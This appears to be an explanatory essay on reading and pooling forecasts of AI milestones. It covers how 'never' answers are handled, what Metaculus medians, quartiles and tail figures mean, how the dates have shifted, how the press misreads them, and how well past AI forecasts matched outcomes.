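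On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction was only slightly better than the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 (lower is better). *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* pooled forecasts on yes/no questions from the best 5, 10 and so on up to 30 people, judged by their past performance. These small groups almost always did worse on average than the whole crowd.

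Performance weights looked much better in Cooke's studies, where they had the best combined score for accuracy and precision in 40 of 49 cases. This is partly because the weights were scored on the same questions used to set them. The panels were also small, often with fewer than ten experts, so one badly overconfident person could distort an equal average. In a crowd of several hundred, one such person has little effect on that average.

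For dates decades away, the weights would also have to come from other questions, since hardly any long-range AI forecasts have resolved. An organiser with a panel of eight experts should probably test them on questions with known answers and weight them accordingly, but doing this for a crowd of a thousand probably wouldn't be worth the effort.

### When some people answer "never"

Every method so far assumes that each forecaster's probability eventually reaches 100%. Some forecasters' probabilities don't, so researchers have to decide how to handle their answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The survey used fixed-probability questions, at 10%, 50% and 90%, about AI that could do a given share of the tasks humans are paid to do. Of the 164 people who finished, 15 gave at least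 one answer of more than 5,000 years. The researchers read these answers as "never", and some of the 15 confirmed this in the comments.

All 15 gave such answers for AI that could do 99% of tasks, whether as a collection of narrow systems or as one broadly capable system. Eight did so for a broad system that could do 90% of tasks, six for narrow systems that could do 90%, and five for narrow systems that could do 50%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left these answers out of the analysis because they couldn't treat them as numbers. The results therefore describe only the people who thought each milestone possible. This makes the milestones look nearer, and the effect is largest for the hardest ones.

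For the broad system at 99%, the mean of people's 50% dates was 106 years away and the median was 50, excluding the "never" answers. If all 15 had put their 50% date beyond the threshold and the other 149 answers were usable, counting each "never" as 5,000 years would raise the mean to about 550 years, and counting it as 10,000 would raise it to about 1,000. The mean would then depend almost entirely on the arbitrary value the analyst chose for "never".

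The median date barely changes if someone answers "never" instead of 5,000 years. Restoring the 15 excluded answers at the late end moves the median to about the 55th percentile of the other 149 answers. That may well still be 50 years, since people favour round numbers. But the median doesn't show how sceptical those 15 people were, because it would be much the same if they had all said 200 years.

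Averaging everyone's probabilities at each date includes the 15 of 164 people who were certain that the milestone would never come. They contribute zero at every date, so the average curve can't rise above 149/164, or 91%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, and the median of the curves reached 10%, 50% and 90% after 28, 56 and 99 years. If the average curve for the other 149 people matched those figures, including the 15 would move the 50% date from 56 years to about 60, and the 90% date from 99 years to nearly 150.

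If one forecaster says "never", that person has no date at any probability, so an average of dates has none either, however many others took part. Suppose B gives only a 30% chance of "never" and spreads the other 70% as before. Her cumulative probability levels off at 70%, so she has no upper quartile, and averaging her dates with A's gives none either. If their probabilities are averaged instead, the median stays in early 2031, the upper quartile moves from 2040 to mid-2042, and the pooled forecast keeps a 15% chance of "never".

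Taking the median of the curves gives a third result. If fewer than half of the forecasters say "never", the median curve still reaches 100% once enough of the others are certain the milestone will have happened. A minority of 9%, or even 40%, then disappears from the far tail. Anyone who commissions a forecast and wants the tail to include these people should average the probabilities and also publish how many people said "never".

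## Reading a published median, interquartile range and tail

Most readers see a pooled forecast as a single line. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's line for the weakly general AI question gave a median of 3 September 2027, followed in brackets by the quartiles, 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

| Step | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Look up what has to happen | Treating two dates for "AGI" as rival answers to one question |
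| Read the median as a date with even odds | Taking it for a predicted arrival |
| Give the bracketed range half the probability | Taking it for the period in which the milestone must come |
| Compare the lengths of its two sides | Taking a long late side for a safety margin |
| Look for a separate tail figure | Assuming that the quartiles settle it |
| Remove the dates that have passed | Taking a later median for a belief in slower progress |
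| Compare centre and width with older copies | Missing a change that leaves the median where it was |

### The median and the quartiles

A median of 3 September 2027 leaves an even chance that no such system will have appeared by then. If the probability is spread evenly on each side of the median, the chance of an announcement in September 2027 itself is only 1% to 2%.

The bracketed range holds half the probability, with 25% before 23 September 2026 and 25% after 1 November 2029 or on "never". If such forecasts are well calibrated, half of the outcomes should fall outside their ranges. People used to the error margins of opinion polls, which normally cover 95%, will expect far fewer. The background text of the original question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, adds to the confusion by calling a 25%–75% range a "confidence interval".

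The interquartile range extends from 11 months before the median to 26 months after it. Each side holds 25% of the probability, so the late side is longer because its probability is spread more thinly, not because forecasters added extra months to be safe. If the milestone hasn't come by the median date in September 2027, the forecast implies an even chance that it will come after 1 November 2029.

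### The tail needs its own figure

The August 2025 forecast for the same question had a median of 19 April 2027, an upper quartile of 5 June 2030 and a 2.3% probability of a date after 2200. On a single logistic curve through that median and upper quartile, the odds that the milestone has happened triple every 3.13 years. The year 2200 is 55 triplings after the median, so the curve puts practically no probability on later dates.

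A logarithmic axis gives late dates more probability, but still far less than Metaculus displayed. With a zero point in 2018, the odds that the milestone has arrived triple each time the distance from 2018 grows by about a third. The year 2200 is just over ten triplings past the median, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 78,000 that the milestone arrives later. Metaculus displayed 1 in 43, so nobody could have worked out the tail from the quartiles.

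The tail can also change while the quartiles barely move. On 18 July 2025, Metaculus showed an upper quartile of 9 May 2030 and a 1.5% probability of a date after 2200. Six weeks later, with 11 more forecasters, the upper quartile had moved out by 27 days and the tail probability had grown by half. A published tail of 2% is therefore a rough figure, and a difference between 1.5% and 2.3% isn't worth interpreting.

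Lists of questions omit the tail. A reader who sees only the October 2026 line knows that a quarter of the probability lies after 1 November 2029, but not how much lies after 2100.

### Removing the dates that have passed

A reader who is sure that no system has qualified so far can remove the past dates from an old forecast, as with the question about multiple-choice tests:

F(t, given not yet) = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

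On 26 July 2026, the median for the weakly general AI question was 23 August 2028, 16 months later than the August 2025 median. Forecasters seem to have come to expect slower progress. One way to check this is to update the August 2025 forecast only on the fact that no system had qualified by July 2026.

1. On the old forecast, 26 July 2026 falls 198 days into the 465 between the lower quartile and the median. With the probability spread evenly, F(now) is 0.25 + 0.25 × 198/465, or 0.356.
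2. That leaves 0.644 for later dates, and half of it is 0.322.
3. The new median is where the old F reaches 0.356 + 0.322, or 0.678.
4. This is 71% of the way from the old median to the old upper quartile, in mid-July 2029.

The median should therefore have moved 27 months later just because the milestone hadn't happened, but it moved only 16 months. Forecasters did push the median date back, but that doesn't mean they thought AI was progressing more slowly.

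It also doesn't follow that they thought it was progressing faster. The July 2029 date depends on drawing straight lines between the published points. Using a constant yearly chance between those points gives mid-May 2029 instead. The date would move back to August 2028 only if 18 of the 25 percentage points between the old median and upper quartile fell in the first 16 months of that 37-month span. The density would then be about 20 points a year in the period before the median, about 13 in those 16 months, and about 4 in the rest of the span, which would not be far-fetched.

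The newer forecast also includes probability on dates that have passed, so a fair comparison of the medians has to remove that probability from both forecasts. No quartiles are available for July, but five weeks earlier Metaculus showed a median of 23 June 2028 with quartiles of 11 November 2026 and March 2032. If the probability density was the same just before the lower quartile as just after it, about 19% of the June forecast lay in the past. If forecasters put more probability on the months immediately ahead, the share could have been nearer 10%.

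| | 20 June 2026 | 26 July 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median on display | 23 June 2028 | 23 August 2028 | 3 September 2027 |
| That forecast, past dates removed | March to November 2029 | No quartiles to work from | November 2028 |
| August 2025 forecast, past dates removed | May 2029 | July 2029 | November 2029 |

In June the two lower rows roughly agree, so the crowd's view of the remaining future had hardly changed since August 2025. By October its forecast dates were about a year earlier.

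A reader who thinks an existing system may already qualify should keep some of the probability on past dates. Some of it comes from people who think one does, and they had no reason to revise their forecasts when another month passed without news. In October 2026 the lower quartile was 33 days in the past, so more than a quarter of the pooled probability was on dates already over.

The crowd also grew, from 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 to about 1,800 in July 2026. Even if the later figure was rounded up from 1,750, at least 76 forecasters were new. If Metaculus still uses the weights it once described, the newest 55 forecasts carry about half the weight on a question of this size. Newcomers alone could therefore have produced a shift of 16 months, or hidden a larger one.

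### How the Metaculus dates have moved

Stored copies of the two question pages give a partial history. The storage dates of the older copies are unreliable, so the tables order those copies by number of forecasters, which grows over time.

**Weakly general AI**

| Copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Width in years | After 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,516 forecasters | 12 Dec 2025 | 12 Nov 2027 | 22 Jun 2032 | 6.5 | 1.8% |
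| 1,523 forecasters | 25 Dec 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 | 30 Mar 2032 | 6.3 | 2.0% |
| 18 July 2025 | 28 Dec 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 | 4.4 | 1.5% |
| 31 August 2025 | 9 Jan 2026 | 19 Apr 2027 | 5 Jun 2030 | 4.4 | 2.3% |
| 30 October 2025 | | 17 Oct 2027 | | | |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Mar 2032 | 5.3 | |
| 26 July 2026 | | 23 Aug 2028 | | | |
| 26 October 2026 | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 | 3.1 | |

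**General AI**

| Copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Width in years | After 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,421 forecasters | 2 Jun 2027 | 29 Nov 2031 | 23 Apr 2042 | 14.9 | 2.3% |
| 1,437 forecasters | 26 Jul 2027 | 1 Jan 2032 | 9 Apr 2043 | 15.7 | 2.7% |
| 1,499 forecasters | 10 Oct 2026 | 4 Apr 2030 | 18 Apr 2038 | 11.5 | 1.7% |
| 9 August 2025 | 28 Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 14.0 | 1.4% |
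| 30 October 2025 | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 16.7 | |
| 26 February 2026 | | Apr 2033 | | | |
| 15 March 2026 | | Sep 2032 | | | |
| 20 June 2026 | 20 Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 | 12.2 | |
| 26 July 2026 | | Oct 2032 | | | |
| 26 October 2026 | 26 Mar 2028 | 8 Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 8.5 | |

Comparing neighbouring rows shows roughly how noisy the forecasts are. Between the first two copies of the general AI question, 16 people joined, the median moved by a month and the upper quartile moved by a year. In early 2026 the median moved seven months earlier in less than three weeks, then moved most of the way back by June. Moves of half a year on this question probably mean little, and the upper quartile is even less stable.

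The median and the width of the interquartile range often change separately. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the general AI median moved four months earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. Over the same period, the lower quartile moved five months later and the upper quartile four years earlier. A reader following only the median would have missed that the forecasts had become much more concentrated around nearly the same date. Metaculus also seems to have shortened the question's range during those months, and converting old forecasts to the new range may account for some of the narrowing.

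On the weakly general AI question, the interquartile range narrowed between the 1,516-forecaster copy and August 2025 because the upper quartile moved two years earlier while the lower quartile stayed near the turn of the year. The lower quartile has little room to move earlier because it is already close to the present date.

From June to October 2026, the forecasts for both questions shifted and narrowed. The general AI median moved earlier by more than two years and the upper quartile by nearly five. A narrower pooled forecast can mean that each forecaster has become more certain or that forecasters disagree less, and the quartiles don't distinguish the two.

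These changes are small compared with an earlier one. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the weakly general AI median moved more than 16 years earlier in about a year, from October 2042 to January 2026. By comparison, the medians in the first table are all within 16 months of one another. At some point the weakly general AI median stood at 18 October 2025, the date that the creator of the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* copied into its description.

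### Three dates for "AGI" in mid-2026

By mid-2026, well-known forecasting organisations had published median dates for AGI of 2028, 2032 and 2050.

| Median | Event | Forecasters | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | One system passes four tests, each easy for a graduate | About 1,800 Metaculus users | None |
| October 2032 | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | About 1,900 Metaculus users | None |
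| 2050 | Most of the LEAP panel agrees that AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | LEAP's experts | It happens before 2100 |

The four-year gap between 2028 and 2032 comes mostly from the questions' different definitions. Both groups of forecasters are volunteers on Metaculus, and many people have probably answered both questions, though nobody outside the site can tell how many. The gap was over five years in August 2025 and a little over three in October 2026, so a reader can't get the date for the question with harder tests by adding a constant to the other date.

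The 18-year gap between the Metaculus median of 2032 and LEAP's median of 2050 is harder to attribute to separate causes. LEAP's condition doesn't explain it, because removing the condition would move LEAP's median to about 2057 and widen the gap. If 10% of the Metaculus probability lay after 2100, applying the same condition there would move its median earlier by less than a year.

Part of the gap comes from who was asked. LEAP put the same question to experts and superforecasters, and the superforecasters' conditional median of 2047 differed from the experts' by three years. Metaculus users may differ from both groups by more than that, because they choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in the subject.

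Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two questions define the milestone. A system could pass four tests years before it outdoes top professionals on 90% of non-physical work, and the panel might take another few years to agree that it had. This is a judgement, because nobody has asked the same group both questions. The Forecasting Research Institute could settle much of this by asking the LEAP panel the Metaculus question.

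When the forecasts were made also matters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that LEAP's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. Comparing its forecast of 2050 with Metaculus's October figure would widen the gap by two years only because the Metaculus forecast was made later.

Lee also discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its list of predictions for the coming twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI, so this forecast can't be compared with any other. The AI Futures Project forecasts a much narrower milestone than any in the table, an "automated coder" that can take over the programming at an AI company. One of the project's members puts that milestone at 2028, which matches the Metaculus median only by coincidence.

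### How press reports go wrong

By July 2023, The Decoder had written that Metaculus "currently predicts that there will be a weak human-like AI in January 2026". (The July 2023 date comes from a repost, Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023).) January 2026 was the median, so the forecasters gave a 50% chance that the system would come later or never, which the quoted sentence omits.

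The article also reversed the definition. The question requires a system to pass four tests that a typical graduate could easily pass, whereas The Decoder wrote that the system should be able to do everything a typical graduate finds easy, which is a far harder milestone.

An article on TechBullion correctly attributes a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033 to a platform with nearly 2,000 contributors. But its opening calls 2033 the "median expert estimate", and its conclusion says the "expert community" is revising its views at record speed. The platform is Metaculus, which is open to anyone, not only experts. The article also says that the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers found a 50% chance by 2040. The published figure was 2047, and 2040 was the result for the half of respondents who were asked for years instead of probabilities.

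ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) puts several forecasts in one table. The Metaculus entry, "Strong AGI extended to ~November 2033", gives no probability and appears a few lines below a company chief's "likely by 2026–2027". Another entry attributes to researchers a "50% probability of AGI between 2040–2050". This almost certainly means that the median dates of various surveys fall in that decade, which leaves plenty of room for AGI to arrive earlier or later. Read literally, it would mean that half of the probability lies within the decade.

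Readers who confuse the median with the most likely date can think a forecaster has changed their mind when they haven't. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared its old most likely date with medians from its new model. It also says the newspapers mistook the model's default settings, which were one member's, for a colleague's views. The group accepts some blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely date.

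The size of this error depends on the skew. Suppose a forecaster's probability follows a log-normal curve, with a median 6 years away and quartiles at 3.5 and 10.3 years. Her most likely date is 3.2 years away. If she tells a newspaper the most likely date one year and the median the next, she will seem to have pushed her forecast back by nearly three years more than she really did.

Organisations can also misread their own forecasts. One LEAP question, quoted in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened. A forecast that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" is not a 30% chance of rapid progress, because somebody certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a few colleagues to choose "rapid".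 Comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the Institute revised its report and the accompanying post after readers pointed out that it had confused the two.

A correct sentence about the October 2026 forecast is longer than a headline, but not by much:

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus users together gave a 50% chance that by 3 September 2027 someone would publicly describe a single AI system able to pass four set tests. They gave a 25% chance that this would happen after 1 November 2029 or never.

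The sentence gives the forecasters, the day, the event and the probability, and it includes the late side of the distribution. It omits the lower quartile because that date had already passed, and explaining this would take a second sentence. A writer with room for only a few words could accurately say "even odds by September 2027".

### Medians and expected values

*Metaculus and medians*, an essay from 2022, argues that a correctly reported median can still be the wrong number to publish. Its example is a Metaculus question about how many monkeypox infections there would be that year. Metaculus displayed the median of 203 people's forecasts, about 248,000, but the same pooled distribution gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. By the essay's calculation, the mean, or expected value, was about 1.7 million counting only outcomes up to the 95th percentile, and 4.7 million counting those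 up to the 99th.

The mean is a better guide than the median for deciding how much vaccine to buy, because harm grows with the number of infections and a small chance of a huge outbreak accounts for most of the expected harm. The median may not reflect such a chance at all. If an event has a 40% chance of killing everybody and a 60% chance of killing one person, the median is one death.

But most of the mean's value comes from the tail, which forecasters think about least. In the monkeypox forecast, nearly two thirds of the larger mean came from the top 5%. *Metaculus and medians* concedes that most contributors had probably thought about their quartiles and hardly at all about the tail. A few people entering absurdly high numbers could also multiply the mean without changing the median.

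One reply said an expected value would be silly for the weakly general AI question, and the essay's author agreed. For a date, whether of AGI or of a food delivery, the author cares much more about the median than the mean, and also cares a lot about the tails. The author suggested treating questions about dates differently from counts of people, or publishing both the median and the mean and letting readers choose.

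That seems right for dates, because hardly any decision depends on how the far tail is spread over later centuries. But some quantities depend on the date, such as the cost of a programme that runs until the milestone arrives. Their expected values are meaningful, and calculating them requires the whole distribution.

Readers also need to notice when a site displays a mean by default. Manifold's general AI market showed a mean of 2036.38 in April 2026, about three or four years later than Metaculus's medians that spring, but the two crowds may not have disagreed. If the probability in Metaculus's June 2026 forecast is spread evenly up to the upper quartile, and the dates after that quartile average about 2049, the mean of that forecast is also 2036.4.

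### Which figure a decision needs

Suppose an organisation has to be ready for a milestone and can choose the date by which it will be. Each year of being ready too early costs E, and each year of being late costs L. Postponing the date by a little costs L if the milestone has already come, which has probability F, and saves E if it has not. Postponing stops being worthwhile when L × F equals E × (1 − F), so the best date is the one where

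F = E / (E + L)

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Be ready when F reaches | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | Upper quartile |
| The same | 50% | Median |
| 3 times | 25% | Lower quartile |
| 9 times | 10% | Usually none |

The median is therefore the right planning date only when being early and being late are equally bad. A hospital protecting its computers against a new kind of attack probably loses far more from a year's delay than from a year's unnecessary expense, so it should plan for the lower quartile or an earlier date. A firm deciding when to scrap a working factory may be closer to the top row.

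This is where removing past dates has practical consequences. The lower quartile for weakly general AI in October 2026 had already gone by, which seems to leave a cautious organisation no time at all. For a reader who is sure that no system has yet qualified, the lower quartile moves to early July 2027, a little over eight months away. (An organisation that really cares about attacks on its computers should of course look for a forecast about those, since neither the SAT nor an Atari game is much of a threat to a hospital.)

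Some people plan for early dates even though they consider them unlikely. A reply to the forum post *Broad Timelines* argues that most people working on the risks of AI should do this because their efforts would matter more if AGI came soon. It argues that fewer people are prepared for that case, that plans made now would still fit because the world will have changed less, and that an early arrival is more dangerous. If someone's work would do three times as much good if AGI arrived before the lower quartile than if it arrived later, those 25% of cases deserve as much weight as the other 75%.

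The argument depends on what a person can finish in time. A research programme that takes ten years does no good in cases of early arrival, however dangerous they are. The argument also weakens as more people accept it, because early arrival is then no longer neglected.

Decisions about long commitments depend on the late end of the distribution. A pension fund considering a power station that pays for itself over 40 years wants to know the chance that AGI will not have transformed the economy by 2066. From the October 2026 line for general AI, with its upper quartile in October 2036, the fund can infer only that this chance is below 25%. It could be 15% or 2%, and the investment might make sense at only one of these. The fund would have to read F(2066) from the full curve on the question's page or ask forecasters about that year directly.

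## Checking the distributions against what happened

A quartile or a tail probability is worth planning around only if similar forecasts have proved accurate. One outcome is rarely enough to judge this, because a distribution with wide quartiles and an open bound gives some probability to almost any date, so testing such forecasts requires a set of them with known outcomes.

### Coverage and luck

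If a set of forecasts is well calibrated, about half of the outcomes fall inside the interquartile ranges. Luck moves that share up or down. With n independent questions, its standard deviation is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For 88 questions, the standard deviation is 5.3 percentage points. Perfectly calibrated 50% intervals would therefore contain between about 45% and 55% of outcomes two times in three, and the share would fall outside 39% to 61% about one time in twenty. For ten questions, the standard deviation is 16 points, so a wide range of results is compatible with good calibration.

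The test is weaker for AI questions because a strong year for language models raises scores on most benchmarks at once. If every pair of the 88 questions has a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 87 × 0.1 = 9.7 times what it would be if the questions were independent. The standard deviation rises to about 17 points, and the 88 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

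Coverage also doesn't show direction. Forecasters could get half their outcomes inside the quartiles and still have every milestone arrive before the median. To catch this, read each outcome off the forecast's own cumulative distribution:

u = F(outcome)

Over many well-calibrated forecasts, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For forecasts of dates, a run of low values means that milestones came earlier than expected. For forecasts of benchmark scores, faster progress than expected gives high values instead.

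A Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, shows how to do this with bins. Traders bet on the length of task that the best AI model would complete half the time. In December 2025 the prices were 16% for under 6 hours, 28% for 6 to 8, 25% for 8 to 12, 17% for 12 to 16 and 15% for anything longer (the total is 101% because of rounding). A result of 10 hours would give a u of about 0.56, close to the median. A result of 16 hours or more would give at least 0.85, well above the upper quartile.

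### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the gap between the whole forecast curve and what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

H(x) is 0 before the outcome and 1 from the outcome onwards. If the question range has length 1, the score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. It equals the average Brier score over every yes/no question of the form "will it have happened by x?".

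Suppose a question has a range of five years and the milestone comes in 2028. Checking the curve only at the end of each year gives a rough estimate of the integral.

| By the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 100% | |
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Squared gap | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.06 |

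A flat forecast, with 20% on each year, would score 0.08. Someone certain of 2029 would score 0.2 and someone certain of 2030 would score 0.4, so the CRPS penalizes a near miss less than a larger one, whereas the log score would treat the two alike. For a person who is certain of one date, the CRPS is the size of the error as a share of the range. A published score of 0.1 is therefore as good as naming a single date with certainty and missing by a tenth of the range.

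The CRPS is a poor test of tail probabilities. The two earlier forecasts had a median of 2032 on a range from 2020 to 2200, and one of them put 5% of its probability after 2200. If the milestone never came, that forecast would have a CRPS of about 0.82 and the other about 0.91, whereas their log scores would differ by 196 baseline points.

### Open questions count too

All of these tests can mislead when an analyst scores only the date questions that have resolved so far. Suppose 100 questions opened at the start of 2020, all with perfectly calibrated quartiles at the start of 2023, 2030 and 2045. By the start of 2023, about 25 of the milestones have happened, all before their lower quartile. An analyst who scores only those questions finds that no milestone fell between its lower and upper quartiles, and wrongly concludes that the forecasters' dates were far too late.

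Adding up F(today) over all the questions, including those still open, avoids the mistake. The total is the number of milestones expected to have happened by now. In the example it is 25, which matches the number that did happen. Readers of a track record for AI dates should check how it treats open questions.

### Metaculus's record up to 2023

In 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its own AI forecasts. It scored forecasts on 64 resolved yes/no questions and 88 resolved questions about dates or other quantities, with lower scores indicating better forecasts.

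| | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Dates and quantities (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction, weighted by past record | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Saying 50%, or drawing a flat distribution | 0.25 | 0.172 |

When the analysts resampled the 88 questions many times, the gap between 0.096 and 0.172 disappeared in fewer than one sample in a thousand. The result for yes/no questions was weaker. An earlier analysis of fewer questions had found a score of 0.237 and called the forecasts little better than chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated community would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on these questions, because many of them were close calls. The record is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

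A flat forecast is easy to beat. On a range of length 1, it scores 1/3 − y(1 − y) when the outcome falls at position y. If outcomes were spread evenly along the range, its average score would be 1/6, or 0.167, close to the 0.172 that Metaculus reported for it. Beating the flat forecast shows that the community had some information about where in the range outcomes would fall, but a simple trend line would provide that too.

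Time-averaging also helped the forecasters. Unlike the flat forecast, which never changed, the community forecast could be updated as news came in, and its score included forecasts made shortly before the close, when much of that news was available.

Always answering 50% is also an easy baseline to beat on the yes/no questions. If 30% of them resolved "yes", someone who answered 30% every time would get a Brier score of 0.21 without reading the questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Holding the community to that 0.21 would be unfair, though, because the person would need to know the 30% rate beforehand.

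How the questions were selected may matter more than the baseline. Metaculus chose questions by category, so the sample covered funding for AI companies, export bans and the popularity of research fields as well as AI capabilities. The analysts warned that a good record across such a mixture doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. They also scored only resolved questions, so a long-range date question could enter the sample only if its milestone had come early. Because Metaculus was grading itself, a commenter asked for the data so that outsiders could check the work.

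The log scores in the discussion below the analysis deserve more attention than the headline result. On dates and quantities, the community scored 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction only 0.842, where higher is better. A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and that the Metaculus Prediction had made this worse by pushing the community's forecasts further towards the extremes. Most of the resulting loss in accuracy did not show up in the CRPS.

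### When ranges were wide enough

Forecasters aren't always overconfident about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Some also gave 80% intervals.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
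| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
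| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On three of the five benchmarks, more than 80% of the intervals contained the outcome, which suggests slight under-confidence. Experiments with quiz questions usually find over-confidence. Across all five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%.

But each row contains a single outcome. The 149 intervals for RE-Bench were all checked against the same number, 1.13, so they amount to far fewer than 149 independent tests. (The OSWorld percentage may be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing the article.) The survey gives five related results for benchmarks and two for everything else, and the intervals for those two were too narrow. For revenue, respondents commonly extrapolated growth of two to three times a year,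 but it grew nearly fivefold.

The forecasters were an unusual group, in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared this half's benchmark forecasts with those of the people who expected a later date, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The year of good benchmark forecasts is therefore no reason to prefer either group's date for that milestone.

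### When progress outran the forecasts

Forecasts made further ahead have done worse. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists on 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of them have resolved. These are the probabilities people gave to what AI went on to achieve:

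| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the chances of doing at least that well, all four outcomes fell outside the superforecasters' interquartile ranges. Two fell outside the experts' ranges and one was on the edge. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. So general pessimism about new technology doesn't explain the AI results.

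Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Pooling their forecasts helped a good deal, but the pooled forecasts didn't clearly beat the formula either.

In a more recent survey, the LEAP panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of the year remained. At the pace implied by the experts' forecast, the horizon would reach 3.4 hours in about one more month.

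The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was overtaken even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. A commenter on the article noted that the hard set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. The experts' 2026 forecast therefore amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. That is still a clear miss, but a less dramatic one than reaching the 2030 forecast within weeks suggests.

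In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, also scored his own forecasts.

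| Forecast | Median | Result so far | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, best 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Just below the median; no interval given |
| LEAP public, same question | 3 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Above the median; no interval given |
| LEAP experts, LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Above the median; no interval given |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic revenue by end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion in July | Above the median; no interval given |
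| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro by end of 2026 | 23% | 53% on his figures | Outside his interval, too slow |
| Todd, FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September | Outside his interval, too slow |
| Todd, best 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track, in his view | Inside his interval of 5 to 9 hours, if so |
| Todd, revenue of leading AI companies by end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not final | Inside his interval, but perhaps too high |

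His fifth forecast, for the share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025, also held the outcome of 5.7% inside its interval. Most forecasters had expected 4%. Three hits out of five is about what 50% intervals should produce, and a little low for wider ones. (Todd's 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025 doesn't match the institute's 33%, possibly because the problems change over time. His forecast was too low on either figure.)

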